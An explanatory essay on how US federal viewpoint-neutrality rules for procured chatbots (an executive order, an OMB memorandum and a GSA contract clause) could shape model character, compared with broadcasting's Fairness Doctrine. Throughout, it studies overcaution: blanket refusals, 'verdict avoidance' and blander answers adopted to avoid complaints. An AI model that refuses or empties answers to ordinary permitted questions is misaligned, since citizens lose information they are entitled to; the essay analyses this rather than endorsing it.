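# How viewpoint-neutrality mandates would shape the character of government-deployed AI models

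## Neutrality rules and the character of a model

A viewpoint-neutrality mandate is a rule or contract term that requires an AI model not to favour one side of a political or ideological dispute. Governments have begun to set such requirements when they buy language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The best-known case is Executive Order 14319, which President Donald Trump signed in July 2025. According to Fortune (2025), it bars US federal agencies from procuring AI systems that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas". Few people would defend a slanted government chatbot, but it is much less clear how a neutral one should answer a question on which people disagree.

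A citizen might ask the chatbot on a labour department's website whether raising the minimum wage leads to job losses. The chatbot could refuse, explaining that it does not discuss political topics. It could say that supporters of a rise expect better pay and little harm, that opponents expect layoffs, and that the debate continues. It could give the majority's answer, so if polls showed that most voters expected no job losses, it would say there are none. Or it could describe the evidence and how uncertain it is.

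The evidence on the minimum wage takes some work to describe because the estimates vary. In 2019, *Effects on Employment and Family Income of Increasing the Federal Minimum Wage*, by the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which analyses legislation for the US Congress, gave a median estimate that a $15 federal minimum would put 1.3 million workers, or 0.8 percent of employment, out of a job in an average week in 2025. CBO saw about a two-thirds chance that the loss would be between roughly zero and 3.7 million. Its median estimate for a $12 minimum was 300,000. By 2021 its estimate for $15 was 1.4 million, which a researcher whose remarks Common Dreams (2021) published thought far too high. CBO had concluded that a 10 percent rise in the average wages of affected workers would cut employment by 4.8 percent. The researcher followed CBO's approach but read the studies differently, and estimated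 fewer than 500,000 lost jobs. In December 2023, CBO studied a minimum of $17 by July 2029. It expected about 700,000 people to lose work and thought more than 18 million could get higher pay, according to Maurer (2024), in *Minimum Wage Proposal Would Reduce Poverty but Cost Jobs, CBO Says*. A fair short answer would be that a large rise probably eliminates some jobs, a smaller one eliminates fewer, and researchers disagree about how many.

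A citizen who gets the refusal learns nothing. The two-sided list shows that people disagree, which most people who ask the question already know. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026), which includes a scoring guide for political replies, calls this pattern "verdict avoidance", meaning a long reply that sets out facts for both sides and never weighs them. The majority's answer may be right, but it treats public opinion as if it were economic evidence. Only the account of the evidence gives the citizen much to use. It is also the reply most likely to bring a complaint, because someone who thinks job losses are a myth, or who thinks they are certain and huge, can point to a sentence and call it biased. If complaints harm a supplier under a neutrality mandate, the supplier has a reason to avoid the most useful reply.

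### What character is and where it can be changed

A model's character is the set of stable dispositions it shows across many conversations, where a disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way to a certain kind of request. This is close to the definition in *The importance of AI character* (MacAskill and Davidson, 2026). The paper does not assume that a model's character resembles a human one, so even a system that rigidly follows fixed rules has a character. It also counts the instructions and filters around a model as part of its character, which is useful here because an agency deploys them together with the model. One bad reply to one citizen would hardly matter. But the paper argues that character matters partly because a modest effect on one conversation can become enormous across hundreds of millions.

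A model's disposition can be more or less stable. *Clash of Languages* (2026) reports that the political neutrality of language models shifts with the language of the prompt, so a disposition that an agency has checked in English may not hold when a resident writes in Spanish.

A developer or agency can alter a model's dispositions in four places. The first is the training data, the text a model learns from in its initial, large-scale stage of training. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) note in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that this data can have a political lean, often by accident and sometimes deliberately. An agency that buys a finished model takes no part in this stage.

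Post-training comes next, and it turns a system that predicts text into an assistant that responds to people. Anthropic began adding "character training" at this stage with Claude 3. The company writes down traits and rewards the model for replies that better match them. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists several traits related to politics, including answering so that nobody could tell whether the model was conservative or liberal.

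Most companies keep the details of their character training private, but Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) built a public version in *Open Character Training*. They wrote about ten first-person statements for each of eleven personas, such as "sarcastic" or "loving". A larger model, given those statements, answered a set of prompts, and a small model answered the same prompts without them. The researchers then trained the small model to prefer the larger model's answers to its own. Finally, they had it write about its own character and converse with itself, and trained it on 12,000 of the transcripts. The trained personas held up better than personas set by instructions alone when tested with prompts designed to break them.

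Maiya and colleagues ranked about 150 traits by how readily each of three different models expressed them. Training the models on the same personas raised the average correlation between their rankings from 0.44 to 0.87. The models were small and the personas were not political, so applying this result to government purchasing is a guess. Still, if several suppliers trained their models to one official specification, the models could well become more alike.

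The system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the developer or the deploying organisation places before a conversation, is the easiest of the four to change, and an agency can write its own. The developer's basic rules outrank the agency's instructions, which outrank the user's, but an agency still has a good deal of freedom. Under Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its model to behave, balance on controversial topics is a default that a deploying organisation may switch off, for instance to run debate practice. Anthropic found that its system prompt made a substantial difference to political replies but was not foolproof. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) reviewed 287 papers on such instructions and found contradictory claims about what they can achieve. It warns that policies which treat the text of a prompt as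 a stable control over behaviour may give a "false sense of control", and it examines Executive Order 14319 as one of two cases.

The last tool is the filter, a separate program that inspects what a user sends or what a model is about to return. A filter can block a message or divert it to a more cautious model, but it cannot improve a poor account of the minimum wage. Fisher and colleagues point out that it is hard to score political bias and set a threshold for refusals with the existing tools, which companies built for safety. Anthropic uses classifiers to look for misuse such as deceptive campaigns, and relies on character training and the system prompt for even-handedness, according to *An update on our election safeguards* (2026).

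A mandate reaches further when a developer meets it by training the model than when an agency meets it through a system prompt. The prompt affects only that agency's chatbot, whereas a trained trait is present wherever the developer sells that model.

### Three rules that share a name

People use "neutrality" for at least three requirements. A rule may require a model to avoid contested content, meaning questions on which sizeable groups disagree about values, facts or both. It may require the model to balance such content by including the opposing views. Or it may require the model not to slant it, which means applying the same standards whichever side a claim or request comes from. Which of the four replies about the minimum wage would comply depends on the requirement.

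| Reply | Avoid contested content | Balance it | Do not slant it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Passes | Fails, if the model has a duty to answer | Passes, if both sides meet the same refusal |
| Two-sided list | Fails on a strict reading | Passes | Passes, if each side gets equal care |
| Majority's answer | Fails | Fails | Fails in principle, but can pass a test |
| Account of the evidence | Fails | Depends on what "balance" means | Passes |

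The most important entry is the one for balance and the account of the evidence. A reply that reports the CBO's range and the lower estimate passes if balance means proportion, but is likely to fail if balance means equal space, because it isn't half for and half against. Wikipedia's editors use a proportional rule, which *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) adapts into a definition for judging articles: they should present all significant viewpoints fairly and proportionally, without exaggerating fringe views or stating seriously contested assertions as facts. This standard is demanding because somebody has to decide which views are significant and in what proportion to present them. A contract officer may find it easier to check for equal space by counting paragraphs.

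Balance and the absence of slant also come apart in practice. Anthropic tested six models with 1,350 pairs of requests, each pair asking for help on the same topic from opposing political sides, and scored separately whether a model helped both sides equally well, whether it mentioned opposing views, and whether it refused. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, scored 96 percent for even-handedness, yet only 34 percent of its replies acknowledged the other side. A model can write an equally good one-sided essay for each camp. Under a no-slant rule that is fine, and under a strict balance rule it is a failure twice over. (Anthropic ran the test with its own model as grader. OpenAI's GPT-5 gave broadly similar results when it did the grading.)

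A no-slant rule has a weakness of its own, which is that a test can only detect differences. *Clash of Languages* measures refusal and hedging, meaning added caveats and opposing arguments, by subtracting the score for the "pro" request from the score for the "con" request. Two flat refusals give a gap of zero. So do two thorough answers. The majority's answer can slip through in a similar way. One of the approximations to neutrality that Fisher and colleagues formalise, "uniform neutrality", requires that

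M(x | K) ≈ M(x | L),

where M is the model, x is the question, and K and L are two sets of background information that might accompany it. A chatbot that gave everyone the popular view of the minimum wage, whoever they were, would satisfy this perfectly.

John Rawls distinguished neutrality of procedure, of aim and of effect, and, as *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) recounts, thought neutrality of effect plainly impossible. For a model, neutrality of effect would mean leaving people's political opinions unchanged. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a chatbot that never changed anyone's mind on politics would have to withhold the facts most likely to do so. If the citizen supports a $15 minimum wage and has never heard of the CBO's estimates, hearing them may weaken that support, but this doesn't make the reply defective. Neutrality of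 aim is not much easier to enforce because, as Fisher and colleagues observe, nobody can fully establish what a decision-maker intended. The remaining option is neutrality of procedure, enforced through rules about what a reply must contain and tests that compare one reply with another.

Fisher and colleagues go further and argue that no procedure is strictly neutral either, because saying nothing favours whichever side is already stronger and the middle of the political spectrum is itself a political position. This seems right, but it is a weaker claim than the one in their title, since they also conclude that neutrality comes in degrees and is worth approximating. The practical question is which approximation a mandate requires and what a developer then trains a model to do.

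### Values and facts

Whether raising the minimum wage reduces employment is a question of fact, even though the answer is uncertain. That answer bears on whether the government ought to raise it, but this is a question of value that no estimate can settle. Two people could accept every figure in the 2023 study and still disagree about whether higher pay for 18 million people is worth leaving 700,000 without a job.

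Balance is a much better rule for the value question than for the factual one. A government chatbot has no obvious authority to settle the value question, and giving each side's best case helps the citizen. On the factual question, equal treatment makes sense only to the extent that the evidence is divided. A good answer would include the researchers' disagreement over whether job losses would be 1.4 million or under 500,000, but it would not present the claim that a $15 minimum wage would eliminate 30 million jobs as a comparable view, however many people might believe it.

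Stray and colleagues doubt that factual questions can be cleanly separated from value questions. Their study used 20 value questions, including support for a $15 minimum wage, and left out purely factual ones, but they argue that most live controversies mix the two because people disagree about which sources and methods to trust, and that disagreement is partly about values. The minimum wage supports their argument to some extent, since a reader who distrusts the CBO will not be persuaded by its median estimate. But a model can usually separate the parts of a mixed question, reporting the evidence and leaving the choice to the citizen. *Claude's Constitution* blurs this distinction somewhat when it asks for multiple perspectives wherever "empirical or moral consensus" is lacking. The model should set out the competing values when moral consensus is missing, and say how strong the evidence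 is for each estimate when empirical consensus is missing.

*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) shows that people can apply a distinction of this kind fairly consistently. The researchers treat neutrality as a property of a question and its answer together. Their procedure first sorts a question by type, for example factual, "should", or a request to argue one side, and then applies a standard made for that type. An answer fails if it refuses a request to argue a side, or if it treats a weakly supported claim as the equal of a well-supported one. Two experts independently labelled about 160 replies, and their agreement was 0.72 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, slightly above the researchers' preset minimum of 0.67. That is respectable, but it shows only that two trained people can follow the same instructions, not whether politicians and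 voters would accept them. The researchers do not claim that their instructions are the only or the best ones.

### What broadcasting can and cannot show

Governments have imposed neutrality on speakers before, most notably on broadcasters, through the US Fairness Doctrine, which lasted until 1987, and the British standard of due impartiality. Broadcasters and AI suppliers face a similar incentive, because a public body that judges their neutrality can take away a station's licence or a supplier's contract. If stations responded by dropping controversial subjects, suppliers might do likewise. But any caution in a model has to come from the company that trains it, and that company can retrain the model once and affect every later conversation, whereas an editor decides programme by programme. Any listener can complain about a broadcast, but a chatbot answers each person in private, so an empty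 or slanted reply may go unnoticed even when thousands of others resemble it. However, testers can put matching requests to a model from both political sides, a check that regulators could not perform on a station by making it repeat an interview with the parties swapped. Finally, an agency that deploys a chatbot is choosing what to tell the public in its own name, while a broadcasting regulator polices what other people say.

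## What the US federal rules require of a model

Three documents set the terms on which US federal agencies must buy chatbots. Executive Order 14319 sets out two principles. A memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal spending and purchasing, lists what agencies must ask of suppliers. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of much of the government, has written a contract clause that makes some of these requirements binding on suppliers. None of the three documents requires a model to avoid contested content, and several provisions discourage refusal. The pressure towards caution comes mostly from the provisions for detecting and punishing breaches.

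### The two principles

President Trump signed the order on 23 July 2025, and the Federal Register published it as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). The order allows agencies to procure only language models whose developers followed its two "Unbiased AI Principles".

The first principle, truth-seeking, requires a model to be truthful when a user wants facts or analysis. The model must prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty "where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". It must therefore add a caveat when the evidence is weak or mixed, but need not add one merely because voters disagree. Of the four replies about the minimum wage, this principle clearly favours the one that sets out the evidence, including the CBO's range and the lower estimate. A refusal is harder to judge, because it contains no falsehood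 but does nothing for scientific inquiry. Information is nearly always incomplete in some respect, so a supplier worried about complaints could cite this wording to justify a caveat on every answer. Only the general duty to be truthful discourages such overuse.

The second principle, ideological neutrality, requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate responses in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must also not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's outputs unless the user has asked for those judgments or they are "readily accessible" to that user.

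The ban on encoding covers only what a developer intends. It does not cover a political lean that a model picks up accidentally from its training data, although the model might still fail the duty to be neutral. The exception allows a model to take sides in two situations. The first is when the user prompts the judgment, as when an agency speechwriter asks for the best case against a $15 minimum wage. The second is when a developer has built in a judgment but lets users see it, which makes it "readily accessible". The order directed OMB to let suppliers meet this transparency requirement by disclosing a system prompt, specifications, evaluations or similar documents, and, where practicable, to avoid demanding model weights, the numbers a model learns in training.

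Taken alone, the disclosure option allows a model to have any political lean that its developer discloses. A developer could train a model to favour free markets and comply with the ban on encoding ideological judgments by publishing the specification. That model probably would not comply with the duty to be neutral, which has no exception for disclosure. A careful supplier will probably publish its specification and also remove the lean.

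Of the three kinds of neutrality rule, this is closest to a ban on slant, combined with a duty of accuracy. The order does not use the word "balance" or call for equal space.

The order treats DEI less even-handedly. For AI, its opening section defines DEI to include suppressing or distorting facts about race or sex, manipulating how outputs represent race or sex, and discriminating on either basis. A model can avoid all of those and still answer every question. But the definition also includes the "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism, and it is less clear how a model should comply with that part. Suppose a civil servant asks why researchers send employers identical job applications under different names. A good answer will mention unconscious bias as one possible explanation of the results. A model that explains the idea without endorsing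 it is probably safe, but the order leaves this unclear, and a supplier can lower the risk by training the model to say less about the whole subject. Saying too little is also risky, because suppressing facts about race or sex counts as DEI too. The order's examples include no conservative or libertarian doctrine, so they give suppliers much less guidance on other kinds of slant.

The administration argues that Americans will rely on AI to learn and to inform themselves, and that an agenda built into a model can distort the information they get. The order gives three examples without naming the models. One changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings in pictures. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but complied when the request concerned people of other races. A third asserted that a user should not "misgender" somebody even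 if doing so were necessary to stop a nuclear apocalypse. The order accepts that the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market, and rests on the narrower claim that the government is obliged not to buy untruthful ones.

This case is reasonable but limited. A historical picture with the wrong Founding Fathers is inaccurate, and people of any politics should object to a model that grants a request for one race and refuses it for another. The second example also shows that the administration regards selective refusal as a form of bias, which is evidence against reading the order as encouraging models to say nothing. But two of the three examples concern images, while the principles bind only models that answer in natural language. Three anecdotes of bias in the same political direction also cannot show how common the problem was, or whether models erred in the other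 direction too.

### What suppliers must hand over

OMB's director, Russell Vought, issued the guidance on 11 December 2025, three weeks after the order's deadline. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), usually cited as M-26-04, restates both principles but drops the words "such as DEI" from the second. It covers every language model an agency procures, whatever the use. National security systems are exempt, though OMB encourages agencies to apply the guidance to them where practicable. The order has no expiry date, but the memorandum lapses in December 2027 unless the director decides otherwise.

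In every solicitation for a language model, an agency must request the developer's acceptable use policy; a "card" summarising matters such as training, known risks and test scores; resources such as tutorials that help people use the product; and a channel through which users can report outputs that violate the principles. Large developers commonly publish the first three anyway, so requiring them does little to shape a model's character.

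An agency may ask for more if the planned use calls for it, and Vought notes that models facing the public may do so. (For a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents, he expects truth-seeking to matter more than neutrality.) The longer list has several items that bear on how a model answers:

| What an agency may request | Disposition it rewards |
|---|---|
| Results of bias tests, for example with pairs of political prompts | Equal treatment of both sides, which may mean equally good answers or equally flat refusals |
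| Scores for bias, helpfulness, honesty or accuracy on ambiguous and straightforward questions | Answering, since a refusal should lower a helpfulness score |
| The types of output that filters restrict | Narrow filters, because a block on all politics would be visible to the buyer |
| System prompts, especially on information that is contradictory or open to interpretation | Following a written policy on contested content, perhaps a bland one |
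| Features that make a model cite its sources | Answers that a reader can check |

On paper, the memorandum is fairly good at discouraging evasiveness. An official who receives all of this could tell if a supplier's model treats both parties alike only because it refuses both. But agencies may request this information and don't have to, and one that asks only for bias results would not learn how useful the answers were.

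The reporting system encourages cautious answers. By 11 March 2026, every agency had to have a process for its language model users to report outputs that violate the principles. A civil servant who dislikes a clear account of the evidence can report a sentence from it, but would find little to report in a list of points on both sides. Vought requires no similar process for reporting empty answers, so the complaints that reach a supplier are likely to concern substantive ones. An agency can dismiss a bad report, but the supplier still has to deal with it.

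Under the memorandum, agencies should also identify the relevant documentation requirements as "material to eligibility and payment", to support termination when a supplier refuses to correct identified noncompliance. A supplier is therefore unlikely to lose a contract over one slanted reply. It is more likely to lose one over incomplete paperwork or a refusal to fix what the agency has complained about, so the safe course is to change the model promptly when an official objects. This improves the model if the objection is sound, but makes it worse if the official merely disliked an accurate answer.

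### One clause, three versions

GSA's clause 552.239-7001 puts these principles into the contracts that companies would have to sign. The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), came out in March. GSA published a second draft in June and announced the final text on 28 September, according to the law blog Inside Government Contracts. The final clause became mandatory for new GSA contracts on 19 October. It is a "class deviation", a change to purchasing rules that an agency makes before it goes through formal rulemaking. GSA issues such changes through memorandum RGO-2026-01, *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026). According to the memorandum, a deviation lasts until GSA rescinds it or writes it into the regulation, and contracting officers decide whether to add it to existing contracts.

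| Provision | March draft | June draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's duty | "Commercial efforts" to ensure that the system follows both principles | Must "ensure" that it does | "Reasonable efforts" to make the model respond factually |
| DEI | Named as an ideological dogma | No longer named | No longer named |
| Encoding of partisan judgments | Banned, with no exception | Banned | Ban removed |
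| Refusals based on the supplier's policies | Banned | Ban removed | No reported return |
| Government testing | Secret benchmarks | Disclosure only when bias is the ground for an adverse action | Right to test remains |
| Suspension | Until the supplier resolves "performance issues" | The same | At any time |
| Decommissioning costs | "Reasonable" costs, no cap | Cap set by the contracting officer | Cap of 25 percent of the affected order |

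The neutrality duty changed most. In the March draft, GSA copied the two principles almost word for word, named DEI, and left out the order's exception for judgments that a user requests or can readily see. Without that exception, a supplier could no longer defend a built-in judgment by pointing to a published system prompt. Even the speechwriter's one-sided draft looked harder to defend, although a supplier could fairly reply that the slant came from the user.

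The June draft was stricter only on neutrality, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, a comparison by lawyers at Jenner & Block (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026). Contractors would have to "ensure" compliance, so trying to comply would not be enough. The draft also listed ways ideological content might enter a model's answers, including the choice of training data, fine-tuning, system prompts and the reference documents a model retrieves. However, GSA dropped the mention of DEI.

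An absolute duty is a poor fit for a language model, because its answers vary with the wording of a question. A supplier can't promise that officials will find none of a million replies slanted, but it can reduce the number of replies that could be slanted, most easily by making the model refuse political questions. If the June wording had survived, it would have been the strongest incentive in the federal rules to make models evasive.

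Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, a report for the trade site FedScoop, found that the final clause drops the ban on partisan judgments and nearly all mention of the Unbiased AI Principles. It instead requires contractors to use "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure the model to "respond to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis", to prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.

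The order requires a model to be truthful *in responding* to factual questions, while GSA's final clause requires efforts to make it *respond* to them, a small difference in wording that may matter. Under a literal reading, a supplier that configured a chatbot to refuse every question about the minimum wage would breach the clause, even if the chatbot refused impartially. GSA may only have been shortening a sentence, and it is uncertain how a contracting officer would read the clause. But as written, it makes answering part of the requirement, so a refusal is harder to reconcile with it than with any earlier version of the truth-seeking duty.

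### Refusals

For three months, GSA proposed a much blunter rule. Under its March draft, an AI system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" on the basis of the supplier's "discretionary policies". The ban would have covered both a refusal to discuss the minimum wage and a refusal to help pick military targets, but it was probably aimed at refusals of the second kind. *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*, a note from the law firm Burr & Forman, connects the draft with the government's "very public breakup with Anthropic". That dispute began when the company sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

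GSA added that the ban must not be read as requiring a supplier to retrain a model or alter its weights. A supplier would have had to lift a policy that it enforced through a filter or system prompt, but could have left in place a reluctance that came from post-training. This would have given developers who wanted to keep a refusal a reason to train it into the model, where it would reach every customer and an agency could not switch it off.

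Pullin and colleagues report that in June GSA removed both the ban and the licence to use a system for any lawful government purpose. The government's licence now covered only the commercially available features it needed for the contract. Neither Will's account of the final changes nor the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) mentions the ban's return. According to Wiley, the final clause does override conflicting company policies and terms of service. An agency might therefore argue that a supplier's policy of refusing all political questions conflicts with the duty to make reasonable efforts to respond. That argument would be far weaker than one based on the March ban, since the duty covers only factual information and analysis.

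While the June draft was open for comment, Pullin and colleagues also advised contractors to examine how their systems handle politically sensitive questions and to document cases where models decline queries relevant to government. They said this was partly defensive, because the records would show what technical limits a contractor faced. But a company that follows the advice would also have a list of its model's refusals, which few companies would otherwise keep for an agency's purposes.

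### Tests, suspension and costs

All three versions let the government run automated tests on a supplier's model, using the government's own benchmarks. The final clause lets the government assess a model's safety and truthfulness, check it for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and add further criteria of its own choosing. The March version did not require GSA to disclose its questions or methods, and classed them as government data, which suppliers may not use for training. The June draft required disclosure only when the government cited bias as the basis for an adverse action, and Will reports no wider duty in the final text.

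If the test is secret, a developer cannot train the model to do well only on the test questions. It has to make the model even-handed across the board, which is presumably what the government wants. But the developer does not know the pass mark either, so it will want a margin of safety, and blander answers are an easy way to get one. This makes the scoring of refusals crucial. A model that declines every political question would get a perfect score if the tests only count ideological statements, but would do badly if they also give credit for accurate and complete answers. The clause leaves that choice to the government.

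Discouraging "unsolicited ideological content" favours models that answer the question and stop. If a citizen asks whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment and the chatbot adds that the government owes workers a living wage, most people would call that unsolicited addition ideological. Discouraging such remarks is a benefit, but useful context is unsolicited too. A chatbot that reports likely job losses might add that millions of other workers would earn more, and a reader could see this as either necessary context or advocacy. Even mentioning opposing views, which a strict balance rule demands, could count against a model.

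Another provision gives suppliers a reason to keep a model's behaviour stable. They must tell the government within seven days about a material change that increases bias in the model's output, weakens its safety guardrails or behavioural constraints, or makes it less accurate or truthful. Retraining that alters a model's political answers may therefore have to be reported. This helps an agency know when a model has changed since it was tested. It may also make suppliers slow to correct an overcautious model, because loosening a constraint on political answers could look like a reportable change.

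The order requires a supplier to pay the costs of decommissioning its system if an agency terminates the contract for noncompliance after allowing a reasonable period to fix the problem. GSA's March draft set no ceiling on these costs. In June, GSA introduced a cap that the contracting officer would set in advance, and Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) notes that it also added written notice and a chance to cure before termination. The final clause fixes the cap at 25 percent of the affected order, so a supplier would owe at most $500,000 for decommissioning on a $2 million order. A supplier can budget for a known maximum, which gives it less reason to make its model's answers less substantive to avoid a loss of unknown size.

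The final text, however, makes suspension easier. Both drafts let the government suspend use of a system until the supplier had dealt with performance problems. The final text lets it suspend use "at any time", so an agency no longer needs to point to a fault. The change may be smaller than it looks, because federal agencies can usually end a contract for their own convenience anyway, but suspension is quicker than termination, which is a formal step with paperwork and consequences. An official who dislikes what a chatbot tells the public about the minimum wage could turn it off that afternoon without alleging bias. The power gives suppliers no reason to favor any particular disposition in a model, beyond not displeasing the agency, and they have to guess what would displease it.

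These risks may fall on a firm that has no say in how the developer trains the model, because agencies often get language models through a reseller or a firm that builds the model into other software. According to Wiley's note, the final clause requires a contractor to use best efforts in selecting and overseeing its subcontractors, and to notify the contracting officer within 72 hours of a material violation. A reseller that fears a complaint about political answers cannot change the model's post-training, but it can write a system prompt that forbids political topics or put a filter in front of the model. Contractors with so little control have mainly crude ways to change a model's character. The "reasonable efforts" standard is a useful protection for them because it requires only what they can do.

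### Objections and concessions

Technology companies and civil liberties groups, which seldom agree, both objected to the drafts. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other technology companies objected to the June draft, with the Unbiased AI Principles and the possible exclusion of open-source AI among their main concerns. Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the rule. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), the Electronic Privacy Information Center and Upturn named the principles as a key concern in a joint letter.

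Companies mostly feared a duty they could not meet. Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, reported that Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, greeted the final text with "Hallelujah". Tillipman thinks the changes reflect how unworkable the requirement was, technically and contractually. A contract term needs a test that both parties can apply, but two reasonable contracting officers could apply the phrase "ideological dogma" to opposite answers.

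The civil liberties groups worried more about who would apply the rules. Corynne McSherry, EFF's legal director, told Will that bias is a significant problem and that testing models for it is hard to criticise. McSherry objected to the accompanying reference to ideology, since "ideological content could mean very different things to different people". An administration could label a subject ideological and then decline to work with suppliers whose models discuss it. Quinn Anex-Ries of CDT made a similar point about the softened duty, saying that an official with a political agenda might still read "objectivity" broadly and try to coerce a supplier. But Anex-Ries thought the shorter text left less room for this and would do significantly less harm.

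Both objections imply caution, but they call for different remedies. The "reasonable efforts" standard and the cap on costs go a long way toward fixing an impossible standard, but they do much less to limit an official's discretion, because GSA kept the power to test for ideological content and widened its power to suspend. Judging by the text, the contractors won more than the civil liberties groups did, though not all contractors were satisfied. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, told Will that several remaining provisions could keep technology companies out of the public market.

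GSA also could not waive the order's requirements. The final clause no longer lists the Unbiased AI Principles, but contractors must still provide documentation and testing methods tied to them on request. The order still directs every agency to require compliance with the principles in each new contract for a language model, and M-26-04 explains how. A company that sells a chatbot to the Labor Department may therefore sign GSA's milder clause and still find the original neutrality principle, including its language on dogmas, in the department's own terms.

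### Enforcement so far

Neither Will's reports on the clause nor the law firms' alerts name any supplier that an agency has formally accused of breaking the principles, or suspended or terminated for doing so. It is too early to infer much from this, because agencies had until March 2026 to adopt procedures and GSA's clause has bound new contracts only since October. GSA scheduled the clause to be added in November to the Multiple Award Schedule, the standing contracts through which agencies buy commercial products. An agency could also have settled a complaint with a supplier privately, and then the public would see a changed model but no penalty.

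In the best-known federal action against an AI supplier, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military and surveillance uses of Claude. A divided appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026. No one in that case accused Claude of slanted answers, but it reminds suppliers that a quarrel with one department can become very expensive. That gives them a reason to accommodate officials regardless of how the neutrality rules are worded.

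The most direct complaint under the order itself came from outside the government. In August 2025, weeks after Grok had praised Hitler, the advocacy group Public Citizen and its allies asked OMB in a letter to keep the chatbot out of federal agencies, arguing that it failed the administration's own standards of truth and neutrality. In September, GSA announced an agreement that offered Grok to agencies for 42 cents each. Public Citizen could do little more than write again, because the order creates no right that an outsider can enforce against the government in court. Only an agency can invoke the contract terms, so a supplier is in much more danger when the agency objects to its model than when the agency's critics do.

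## Self-censorship in American broadcasting under the Fairness Doctrine

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American radio and television stations, set out a neutrality rule called the Fairness Doctrine in a 1949 report and abandoned it in 1987. Critics argued that the rule was meant to produce more debate but produced less, because stations found it safer to avoid a subject altogether. Lawyers call it a chilling effect when people withhold lawful speech because they fear a complaint or penalty. The critics were probably right about some stations and some subjects, but there is less evidence than many of them assumed.

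The doctrine imposed two duties on broadcasters, which the U.S. Supreme Court summarised as giving public issues adequate coverage and accurately reflecting opposing views in that coverage. *The Fairness Doctrine and the First Amendment* (Hazlett, 1989) quotes a fuller wording, in which the first duty concerned "vitally important controversial issues of interest to the community" and the second required a "reasonable opportunity" for contrasting viewpoints.

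Neither duty required equal time or balance within a single programme. A station that spent an hour on the case against a nuclear plant could air the case for it the following month, and could choose the speaker and the format. The balance rule was therefore fairly relaxed, but stations also had a duty to cover controversial issues, so on paper a station that said nothing about the plant was in breach.

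Two narrower rules, on personal attacks and political editorials, were stricter. Under the personal attack rule, if a speaker attacked someone's honesty or character while discussing a controversial issue, the station had to tell that person within a week and offer free airtime to reply. Both rules outlived the doctrine until a federal appeals court ordered the FCC to drop them in 2000.

### What a complaint cost

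The FCC relied on complaints to enforce the Fairness Doctrine and didn't monitor broadcasts itself. A complainant had to identify the programme and the issue, and give grounds for thinking that the station's programming as a whole had left out the other side, which could take weeks of listening. *Broadcast Fairness* (Rowan, 1984) describes this difficulty under the heading "Proof Is Hard to Come By". In 1973 and 1974 the FCC received roughly 4,300 formal complaints and ruled against the broadcaster in 19 of them.

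Answering a complaint could take a lot of money and staff time, even for a station that won. When a complaint looked plausible, the FCC asked the station for an explanation, and the station hired lawyers and searched its records. KREM-TV in Spokane, Washington, ran editorials supporting a bond issue for the city's 1974 world's fair, and a viewer complained. The FCC eventually cleared the station, but only after it had spent about $20,000 on lawyers and about 480 hours of its managers' time.

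A station that lost a fairness complaint also had to give up airtime. From 1963, the FCC held that a station that had sold time to one side could not refuse time to the other merely because nobody would pay for the reply. If a small station sold a preacher half an hour for $50 and then had to give an opponent half an hour for free, it would earn $50 for the full hour, when it might have earned more by playing records and advertisements.

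The FCC could refuse to renew a station's licence, which came up for renewal every three years for most of the period, but it almost never did so on fairness grounds. The exception that frightened people was WXUR, a Pennsylvania station controlled by the fundamentalist preacher Carl McIntire, which lost its licence in 1970 and went off the air in 1973. Even in that case, the appeals court upheld the decision mainly because the station had misrepresented its programming plans to the FCC.

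### The chilling-effect argument

Critics seldom set out their argument in full. It needs four premises:

1. Airing a controversial programme exposed a station to costs that a bland programme did not.
2. Ignoring the subject exposed it to smaller costs.
3. Some stations acted on the difference and dropped or avoided controversial material.
4. The speech lost in this way outweighed the speech that the doctrine added.

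A simple inequality shows how the first three fit together. A station airs a programme if

B + qD > pC,

where B is what the programme is worth to the station, p is the chance that airing it brings a complaint the station must answer, and C is the cost of that complaint, including any free reply time. On the other side of the ledger, q is the chance of trouble for ignoring the subject and D is the cost of that trouble. The duty to cover controversial issues was supposed to keep qD large, so that silence would be no refuge.

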